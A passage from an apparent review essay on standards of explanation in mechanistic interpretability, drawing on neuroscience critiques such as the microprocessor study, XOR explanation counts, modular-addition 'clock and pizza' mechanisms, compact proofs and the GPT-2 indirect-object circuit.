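The study undermines the hope that more data will be enough, because Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want. It is still relevant because neuroscientists' analysis tools have mostly changed little over a decade of large-scale data collection, as Mineault (2026) finds in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*.

The test was harsh in some ways, though. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and each game mixes many computations. They say damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also think a better theory would have helped, since someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

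### Testing the tools on artificial networks

A processor is an odd substitute for a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks instead, because their units combine weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who already know the answer can read it into their results and tend to design methods that find the kind of answer they expect.

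Without a known answer, a method has to prove itself by leading to a prediction that a further experiment confirms. Lindsay calls this "experimentally-validated understanding" and grades each use of a method on four levels:

1. The method finds nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret.
2. The result gives some intuition but doesn't suggest an experiment.
3. The result suggests a specific experiment.
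4. Someone runs the experiment, and it comes out as the result implied.

Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. A dimensionality reduction method might separate the activity that reflects the digit from the activity that reflects the noise, but this would reach only the third level. If the separation is real, removing the noise-related activity should improve the network's digit recognition. The method reaches the fourth level if it does.

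In tests on artificial networks, a unit's tuning has been a poor guide to its importance. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes how Lindsay's team looked for artificial versions of "grandmother neurons", cells that supposedly fire only at the sight of one person. The team found units that responded only to certain objects, but those units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. Lindsay's 2022 paper cites several other studies in which the selectivity of single units mattered much less than neuroscientists had assumed.

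Another method did somewhat better. *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content* (2021) applied a method for studying networks of brain regions to an artificial network as it learned. The network became more modular (more clearly divided into groups), as brain scans of people learning had suggested it would. But modularity rose only after the connections had changed for a time without altering the overall structure, and it later fell again. The researchers regard this as partial confirmation. The result shows that the method can detect a similar change in both systems, but not that the change explains how either one learns.

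Lindsay and David Bau also argue for such tests in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). If neuroscientists still need to validate their tools on artificial networks, interpretability researchers have little reason to trust a tool just because neuroscientists use it. Lindsay told a workshop on AI in 2023, "The field that I come from, in my opinion, is not delivering."

### Doubts within neuroscience

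Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist at Harvard, has had both success and disappointment with explaining neural systems by their parts. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), he recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases, researchers could follow signals from one group of cells to the next and break a complex computation down into simple operations, each explained by the properties of the neurons and their connections.

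Ölveczky then turned to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and to complex behaviours that "have stubbornly resisted mechanistic explanations". Ölveczky suggests that explaining them will take new approaches and perhaps a new idea of what understanding is.

Ölveczky's own laboratory trains rats on a task a little like playing the piano. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Teacher and performer*, it is studying how an animal switches between two circuits that solve the same problem, one in the cortex and one below it. A correct description of one circuit would not explain what the rat does when it uses the other.

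Other neuroscientists have similar doubts. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* argues that the traditional mechanistic framework must be replaced by a richer account of how brains generate behaviour over time. The main alternative is to train large AI models to predict brain activity, but The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November that neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help anyone understand how brains work. Interpretability researchers who want to borrow neuroscience's standards therefore have to choose between competing ones.

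However, Ölveczky's experience does not show that the mechanist standard is wrong. The standard gave satisfying results for the retina and birdsong, but researchers have not met it for complex behaviours. We could conclude that those behaviours remain unexplained. To conclude instead that they need a different kind of explanation, we would need a clearly successful example of that kind.

### Explaining a network by its training

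Lillicrap and Kording think they have such an example. Developers specify a network by its data and some short code, which sets its architecture, objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and learning rule. People who know the data and code can rebuild the network, change it in useful ways and predict some of the effects, which is more than most people can do with a list of trained weights.

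Lillicrap and Kording argue that nobody should expect an equally short account of the trained network, because most of what it contains came from the world. A person knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle implies these facts. They note that researchers had not readily compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could not understand even the compressed versions.

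Scientists sometimes hope for a middle level of description, like the one physicists have for gases. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carries effects of experience going back to the animal's birth.

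One difficulty is that the recipe is not short, because it includes the data. In an earlier review, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), Lindsay asks whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can take in a whole dataset, and settle for understanding how learning turns it into a working system. Their approach leaves out a lot if the data matter most. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind told The Transmitter that, given a reasonable architecture, the data and the training process have much more influence on what a network represents.

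*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is the most developed version of this approach. It proposes a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how networks change during training. In the simplest case, each step of training follows the rule

**θ**new = **θ**old − *η*∇*L*(**θ**old)

where **θ** is the list of all the weights, *L* is the network's error on the training data, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Researchers can write this rule down exactly and record every quantity in it. In the paper's words, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." The obstacle is complexity, because millions of weights change together and affect one another.

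The theory has had some practical success. The best step size for a small network is normally wrong for a large one, but theorists worked out how to scale networks so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Developers can therefore choose it on a small model, which is cheaper to train, and reuse it on a large one. Evidence also suggests that details of the architecture sometimes matter little. Image generators with different architectures produced almost identical pictures when they started from the same random noise.

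Training can also explain particular behaviours. GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters, for example, may arise because "30" is more common in text, an explanation that people could suggest without examining the model's activations. But this kind of explanation does not identify the mechanism in Pythia-1b. The main attention head for agreement changed during training, even though the developers used the same recipe throughout. Someone who knew only the architecture, objective, data and learning rule would have had to rerun the training and look inside the network to discover this.

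*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and does not present the first as a replacement for the second. It says that learning mechanics could explain why mechanisms form and when researchers can expect features to be directions in a network's activations, but that it is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. So even with the strongest version of explanation by training, researchers still need criteria for explanations of the trained network.

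### The complex-systems objection

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott attack the search for mechanisms more directly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections and produce patterns that no part shows alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns.

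Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, at least a billion times as much as an explanation a person can hold in mind, which might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

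A shorter description has to omit something, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list more than a decade of disappointments. In one, researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, but the components they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument about size is convincing for a whole model but weaker for a single behaviour. A language model's terabytes hold what it needs for millions of tasks, and an account of subject-verb agreement can ignore nearly all of them. The argument about unusual cases applies to single behaviours too. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b failed when a sentence had an added adverb, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict. But studying a mechanism can also reveal unusual cases that nobody had noticed.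 Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict errors on long nested lists, a result that came out after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay.

The list of disappointments also shows that researchers can detect bad explanations. They randomised the weights and found that some saliency maps were uninformative. In another of the essay's examples, a neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging such work claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole field. That seems right, since some claims have failed clear tests and others have passed them.

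Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. But a researcher who labels a pattern "honesty" still has to show that the model uses it to represent honesty, and that changing it doesn't affect behavior in some other way. Parasite features are also directions across many neurons, and they show how easily this can go wrong. An explanation built from these higher-level units therefore still has to be tested.

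The comparison with weather also conflicts with Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because air has useful large-scale properties such as temperature and pressure. If neurons are as individual as Lillicrap and Kording believe, a network may have no equivalent. Sceptics who accept both the comparison and the argument would have to identify large-scale properties that a network does have, and show that these predict its behaviour.

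*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on an online forum, takes the complexity argument further. It suggests that an advanced AI system and its surroundings may be **computationally irreducible**, meaning there is no faster way to find out what will happen than to let it happen. Studying the system's internal data closely would then be unlikely to give reliable predictions. This may be true of an AI system's exact actions over a long period, but it doesn't rule out narrower predictions, such as which sort of list will confuse a model. The post also accepts that coarser models of a system might make limited but reliable predictions.

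### How networks differ from brains

A common reply to the sceptics is that networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every weight and activation, copy the network, damage one copy and keep the other intact. Most networks also give exactly the same output each time they process the same input. Lindsay adds that when a result doesn't fit, a neuroscientist can blame a brain region that nobody recorded or a change in the animal's state, but someone with full access to a network has to admit that the explanation is at fault.

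This reply does not rebut the microprocessor study, because Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to the chip. Access makes good experiments possible, but researchers still have to devise them. Jonas and Kording could read, copy and rerun everything, and the standard analyses still failed.

Two other differences matter more. Jonas and Kording could not choose what the chip computed at a given moment, whereas interpretability researchers can give a network sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can also build controls that are impossible with a brain, such as null networks or copies retrained on different data. Compiled networks, like the two that Shi and colleagues used, serve the same purpose as the microprocessor because researchers already know how they work.

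Lillicrap and Kording suggest that real brains could be easier to explain than artificial networks if brains are strongly modular, nearly linear or very noisy. A method that works on brains because they have distinct modules could then fail on a network that has none. Lindsay points out that most artificial networks have no random variation between trials and no electrical rhythms, so neuroscientists' methods for studying these are of little use on them.

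### Methods and criteria

The best reply to the microprocessor study is that it tested methods, and a method can fail while the criteria for success remain sound. Jonas and Kording needed criteria to say that the methods had failed. They mention being able to repair a broken system and being able to replace a part with an artificial one that does the same job. They also cite Marr's levels and say scientists should want to understand a brain at all of them.

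The criteria described in earlier sections would also have prevented the false conclusions about the chip. Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism would correctly include many of the 186 transistors in the mechanism for a game, but it would not show that they were specialised for that game. Hu and colleagues require evidence of a part's role, as well as its relevance, to show specialisation. They also distinguish information that is present from information that is used, so tuning to brightness would not be enough to show that a transistor controls brightness. Requiring researchers to say what each part does next would prevent them from mistaking the match with the clock for a complete mechanism.

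Sceptics can answer that a criterion is of little use if the available methods cannot meet it. This problem is serious for research on the cortex but less serious for neural networks, because researchers have already met demanding criteria in a few small cases, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the quotation-mark circuit in a sparse transformer. These cases are much simpler than most of what a large language model does, so they don't show whether explanations of more complex behaviour can meet the same criteria.

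Not every criterion from neuroscience transfers equally well:

| Criterion | Does it suit networks? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the behaviour precisely, including its failures | Yes | Nothing in it depends on biology, and new test inputs are cheap |
| Show that the system uses the information, and what each part does with it | Yes | The mistakes it prevents occur in chips, brains and networks alike |
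| Name parts and causal relations that the system really has | Yes | Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs in a network too |
| Detect each part by several independent methods | For some parts | Engineers put the neurons and attention heads there, but researchers only infer features |
| Give accounts at several levels | As a set of questions | Training need not produce a separate algorithm and implementation |
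| Leave no gaps between stages | Not by itself | A printout of the whole calculation has no gaps and explains nothing |
| Fit what biologists know about cells | No | A network's architecture limits the possible mechanisms instead |
| Predict one brain about as well as another brain does | Not for a single network | Researchers can test an explanation on the very network it describes |

The last criterion, which comes from Cao and Yamins, is reasonable for brains because no model of monkeys in general could match every individual perfectly. That reason doesn't apply to an account of one particular network. If the account predicts only half of the variation in a component's activations, it leaves out the other half, which the network also computes. A researcher may have good reasons to leave it out, but has to show that the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

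The comparison between individuals matters again when a claim covers many networks. Two networks with the same architecture and data can differ because their weights started from different random values, so an account of what they share should not have to predict every activation in each. Researchers can train as many small networks as they need to measure this variation, whereas neuroscientists usually have only a few animals.

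## Whether there is one right explanation

Realists about interpretability think a trained network runs a particular algorithm, and a successful explanation describes it. On this view, if two explanations cover the same behaviour in the same detail but disagree about what happens inside the network, at least one must be wrong. Pluralists accept several explanations of the same network, each suited to a different purpose. Neither side objects to accounts at different levels of description, because a description of the neurons and a description of the algorithm they carry out can both be correct.

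A realist needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. An explanation is **identifiable** if the available evidence rules out all the others a researcher is willing to consider.

### A network with two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. Its input, *X*, is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output, *Y*, is 1 if either of them is 1:

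*A* = *X*,  *B* = *X*,  *Y* = *A* or *B*

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Here that means setting the other components to 0 and checking whether the output still equals *X*. The table shows the output of each possible circuit, including the output after forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0.

| Circuit | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
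|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest doesn't identify a single circuit, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small. Any other preference that treats the two components alike also can't choose between these two circuits, because swapping the components leaves the network unchanged.

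Intervening on single components shows which circuit is right. If *A* were the whole mechanism, forcing *B* to 1 would have no effect, but it changes the output to 1. Only the circuit with both components predicts every column correctly, and a preference for small circuits would have ruled it out.

Even someone who cares only about usefulness has a reason to want the larger circuit. An engineer who thought *A* alone produced the output might disable *A* to switch the output off, but it would stay on. Knowing either of the smaller circuits would be enough to switch the output on.

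Testing a fixed set of candidate explanations on more questions can rule some out but can't add any. The right questions were easy to find here because we know the wiring. In a large network, one pathway may back up another only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal the backup. Sutter and colleagues also proved that more interchange interventions don't help if researchers may match algorithms to activations in any way they like.

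### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The explanations they considered were ways of building XOR from simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR.

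They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations, or more than 45,000 in all. Starting from algorithms, they used interchange interventions to test which neurons might hold the intermediate steps of two formulas for XOR. Both formulas passed with perfect accuracy, with a total of 159 different placements of these steps in the network.

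When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

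These numbers look bad for realists, but many of the explanations disagree less than the counts suggest. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the results in detail. They tried 56 formulas and four passed, including these two:

- (not (*a* and *b*)) and (*a* or *b*)
- not ((*a* and *b*) or not (*a* or *b*))

A certain neuron stands for "not (*a* and *b*)" under the first formula and "*a* and *b*" under the second. The two formulas describe the same signals with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair, with an extra step that doesn't affect the answer.

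Some of the circuit readings differ only about situations that never arise. Two readings of one circuit agree about every neuron except the last, which computes "not *p*" under one reading and "*q* and not *p*" under the other, where *p* and *q* are the neurons that feed into it. These gates give different answers only when *p* and *q* are both 0, which no input to the network produces. A researcher could force both neurons to their 0 values and see what the last neuron does.

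Other differences come from treating every neuron as either on or off. One neuron in the same circuit has at least three levels of activation, so the gate it seems to compute depends on where the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1. A realist could reply that neither gate describes the neuron correctly.

Some of the redundancy is real. Two neurons in that network both carry "*a* or *b*", so a formula can use either one, much as in the two-pathway network. It is consistent to say that each of 85 parts of a network can compute XOR by itself, but calling one of them "the circuit" creates a contradiction. Méloux and colleagues quote several well-known papers that use this phrase.

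So the experiment shows that a perfect score on the standard tests is far from enough to single out one algorithm, not that a small network runs thousands of incompatible ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### Modular addition: the clock and the pizza

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network concerns addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on this task and concluded that they turn addition into rotation:

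1. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, by storing cos *wa* and sin *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. It combines the coordinates of the two numbers to get those of their sum:
   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
   sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*
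3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score about 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because different wrong answers come close at each frequency. McCracken and colleagues report that these networks used three to eight frequencies.

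Nanda and colleagues found the expected wave patterns in the weights and activations, and confirmed the account by ablating frequencies instead of neurons. The explanation also clarified grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts getting new ones right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the rotation mechanism during training and found that it grew gradually, and that the network later removed the components that had memorised the examples.

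This is strong evidence, but Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, point out that Nanda and colleagues did not test whether errors build up when the steps run one after another. They compared each step with the corresponding part of the network and checked the effect of substituting one step at a time. If each of three steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on 3%. Palumbo and colleagues would therefore also test every sequence of steps that starts with the first. They consider these tests necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

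Other networks solve the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) contrasts the rotation procedure, which it calls the "clock", with a second procedure, the "pizza". A real clock face, with 12 numbers instead of 113, shows the difference. To add 7 and 8, the clock procedure adds their angles, 210° and 240°, to get 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The pizza procedure uses the midpoint between the 7 and the 8, which lies in the direction of 7:30. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 1:30. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which the network has to treat alike.

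If the circle has a radius of 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|

On the clock face, 2 and 8 are directly opposite, so their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. A pizza network needs other frequencies to handle such pairs. Researchers can therefore tell the procedures apart because, at a single frequency, the strength of a pizza network's answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, whereas in the clock procedure above it doesn't.

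The clock and the pizza are different mechanisms in different networks, so they are not rival explanations of one network, and a realist can accept both. A single network could also run both mechanisms side by side, and an explanation that described only one would then be incomplete.

The case does show that the task doesn't determine the algorithm, since changing the training settings can produce a different one. Finding numbers arranged on circles doesn't identify the algorithm either, because both procedures start that way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still aimed to explain precisely how a simple two-layer network gets from these circles to the answer. If McCracken and colleagues are right that one abstract algorithm covers both procedures, researchers working at that level of abstraction should count one mechanism instead of two.

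Explanations of a related task, in which the network combines two rearrangements of five or six objects into one, are true rivals. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea of rotation, proposing that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) exactly recreated the experimental setup but concluded that the network relies on cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that share a feature, such as putting the first object third. Both accounts looked valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

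### What makes an explanation valid, and what makes it good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a form of realism. They set four conditions for a valid explanation:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
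- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a chain of causes, step by step and without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that researchers can test.

They also want an explanation to predict the activations at each layer as well as the outputs, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. Their ideal is the network's "ur-explanation", which accounts for its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. They argue that each network has only one.

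Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They argue that a network's success on new data suggests that its internal structure corresponds to something in the world. They also argue that an explanation that successfully predicts the activations at every layer could be far from the ur-explanation only by a remarkable coincidence.

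The second step is reasonable when an explanation has no serious rival. But if two incompatible explanations predict the activations equally well, the step supports both equally. The argument doesn't rule this out, so it doesn't establish that there is only one ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also more pluralist than their definition suggests. They think the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to use it for. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". On this view, there can be more than one good description of the same computation.

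In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list virtues from the philosophy of science to help researchers choose between valid explanations. They regard these virtues as signs of truth, not just conveniences. The table shows four of them and their consequences for the two-pathway network.

| Virtue | Definition | Result for the two-pathway network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the data used to build the explanation, if the explanation is true | Three circuits tie on ordinary inputs |
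| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation | Favours *A* alone or *B* alone, but can't choose between them |
| Hard to vary | No small change would improve the balance of accuracy and complexity | On ordinary inputs, the same result as simplicity |
| Fruitfulness | Probability of data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation | Favours *A* and *B* together, if the new data include interventions |

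In symbols, no small change to a hard-to-vary explanation *E* can increase

log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures complexity. This guards against patching. An account of subject-verb agreement could become more accurate by adding a special rule for every sentence it got wrong, but each rule would also make it more complex. However, a function can have many local maxima, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary.

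Simplicity is also a poor tie-breaker because its three definitions can rank explanations differently, for instance when one explanation has a few complicated parts and another has many simple ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still unclear which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability. They report that sparse autoencoders yielded a unique explanation once researchers preferred short descriptions to few active features. But that explanation is unique only under the new measure, which may not be the right one.

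Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. That would be hard to justify if the aim is to find out what the network does. The virtues are more useful for rejecting an explanation that fits the evidence only with added exceptions. Of the four in the table, fruitfulness is the best guide to the truth because it requires new evidence.

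### Explanations that shorten proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a single test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The researcher uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher bound, or both.

The paper tests the idea on small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, the obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

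Suppose an attention head gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof might compare the head's preferences for pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64² = 4,096, and check the copying separately. It would have to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy would probably be lower than the true accuracy. If the head didn't work as described, the guarantee could be too low to be useful.

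This test would give the right result for the two-pathway network. A proof that describes only *A* has to allow for the possibility that *B* is always 1. The output would then be correct when *X* is 1 and wrong when *X* is 0, so the proof can guarantee an accuracy equal only to the share of inputs that are 1. A proof that describes both components can guarantee 100%. Ablation lets an explanation leave out *B* by setting it to a convenient value, but a proof about the real network has to account for *B*.

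Proofs have also helped with the rival accounts of rearrangements. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both earlier accounts missed much of the networks' internal structure, and offers a more complete account that unifies them. The new account led to useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit it. This is encouraging for realists, because researchers resolved the disagreement by examining the networks more closely, and testing the new account with proofs could also show where it was wrong.

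But a proof of accuracy concerns outputs, so two explanations might support equally good proofs. It also doesn't show why the network makes its remaining mistakes. The transformers in the original study had one layer and no MLPs, and the proofs produced no important new insights into how they work. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, because a proof that assumes the worst about all of them can lose most of its guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a way of evaluating explanations, but note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

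### The shortest faithful description

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure simplicity differently. They want an explanation to describe a network's parts so that the parts, put together, account for the whole. Each description must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part does, within a margin of error the researcher chooses. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they prefer the shortest.

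They measure length in bits and divide it into two costs:

total length = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the length of a description of the parts and their connections. The interpretation cost is the length of the further description people need to relate those parts to concepts they understand. A new way of dividing up the network is an improvement if it reduces the representation cost by at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation cost.

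Suppose a new division of a network saves 500 bits of representation, but its parts take 300 more bits for a specialist to interpret and 600 more for a beginner. The new division is then better by 200 bits for the specialist, while the old one is better by 100 bits for the beginner. The choice can therefore depend on the reader, even when both readers accept the same facts about the network. Gauderis and colleagues accept this and concentrate on the number of bits needed for representation, which is easier to measure and reduce automatically. That number still depends on the choice of code, which is a decision about which kinds of description should be short.

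A realist would also worry that a shorter description could compute nearly the same outputs as the network by a different route. The strict version of the framework requires each original component to keep its function when researchers divide the network differently, but in practice Gauderis and colleagues allow a looser version, in which only the behaviour of the whole has to stay close to the original. Researchers could reduce the risk of a different route by also requiring the parts to respond correctly to interventions, which is optional in the framework.

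The framework is useful because it makes the trade-offs explicit. Two people who agree on the code, the margin of error and the tests can agree on a ranking of explanations, but the ranking doesn't show that the top explanation is the algorithm the network uses. The framework is also a theoretical proposal and not yet a practical tool.

### What evidence would decide

If realists are right, the explanations that survive testing should converge as researchers run more interventions. Explanations that seem to compete should turn out to differ only in their labels, to be parts of a larger account, or to fail a new test. The two-pathway network and the work on rearrangements both fit this pattern, but the first is an invented example and the second concerns small networks with a precisely defined task.

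The best evidence for pluralism would be two explanations of one network, at the same level of detail, that disagree about its internal steps but both correctly predict the result of every intervention. No experiment could then choose between them. Méloux and colleagues mention a possible parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

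Cases where no experiment can distinguish two explanations may be rarer in networks than in physics, because researchers can set any activation to any value. If one explanation implies that a neuron computes AND and another that it computes OR, researchers can test the neuron on inputs for which AND and OR give different outputs. If no possible intervention could distinguish two explanations, a realist who holds that only one is right would have to say what they disagree about.

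The small XOR networks would be a good place to test this. Researchers could start with the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, merge those that differ only in labels, and run every intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results. If one explanation usually survived, the large number found originally would mostly be due to weak tests. If hundreds survived, realists would need either another kind of evidence or a reason to think that larger networks are different.

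Nobody can list all the candidate explanations of a large language model. Until someone finds a way to rule out most of them, researchers should report the alternatives they know about, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. For the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, this would mean reporting the components outside the circuit that also carry part of the signal.

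## What interventions on a part show

Researchers usually choose between rival explanations by changing a part of the network and observing what happens. If removing the part destroys a behaviour, they call the part necessary. If the part can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network is disabled, they call it sufficient. Neither result shows what the part does. The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced from the model's output back to its input. Other researchers have re-examined it for years, and their results show how far such experiments can establish a part's function.

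### A circuit for choosing between two names

The task is to continue a sentence like "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which is the right name's log probability minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

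A model can do the task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Researchers call this attending to those tokens.

| Type of head | Number | Proposed role |
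|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, using the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
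| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise a name's score if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads using **path patching**. They replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence about three unrelated people, but let the change reach only a chosen later component. This separates the head's direct effect on that component from effects that pass through other heads. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

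They also tested what name mover heads do by simulating one attending entirely to a single name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could work in two ways. They could pass on the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (where the first "John" stands). Wang and colleagues separated these by running the model on normal sentences while giving the heads outputs from altered ones:

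| Information about position | Information about the name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1.77 |
| Reversed | Correct | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Counting correct information as +1, reversed as −1 and unrelated as 0, the results roughly follow

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

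When both were reversed, the name movers attended to the first "John" instead of "Mary", as the proposed role implies. This is better evidence of function than a drop in performance because the experiment distinguishes two accounts of the heads and shows the effect at the next step.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

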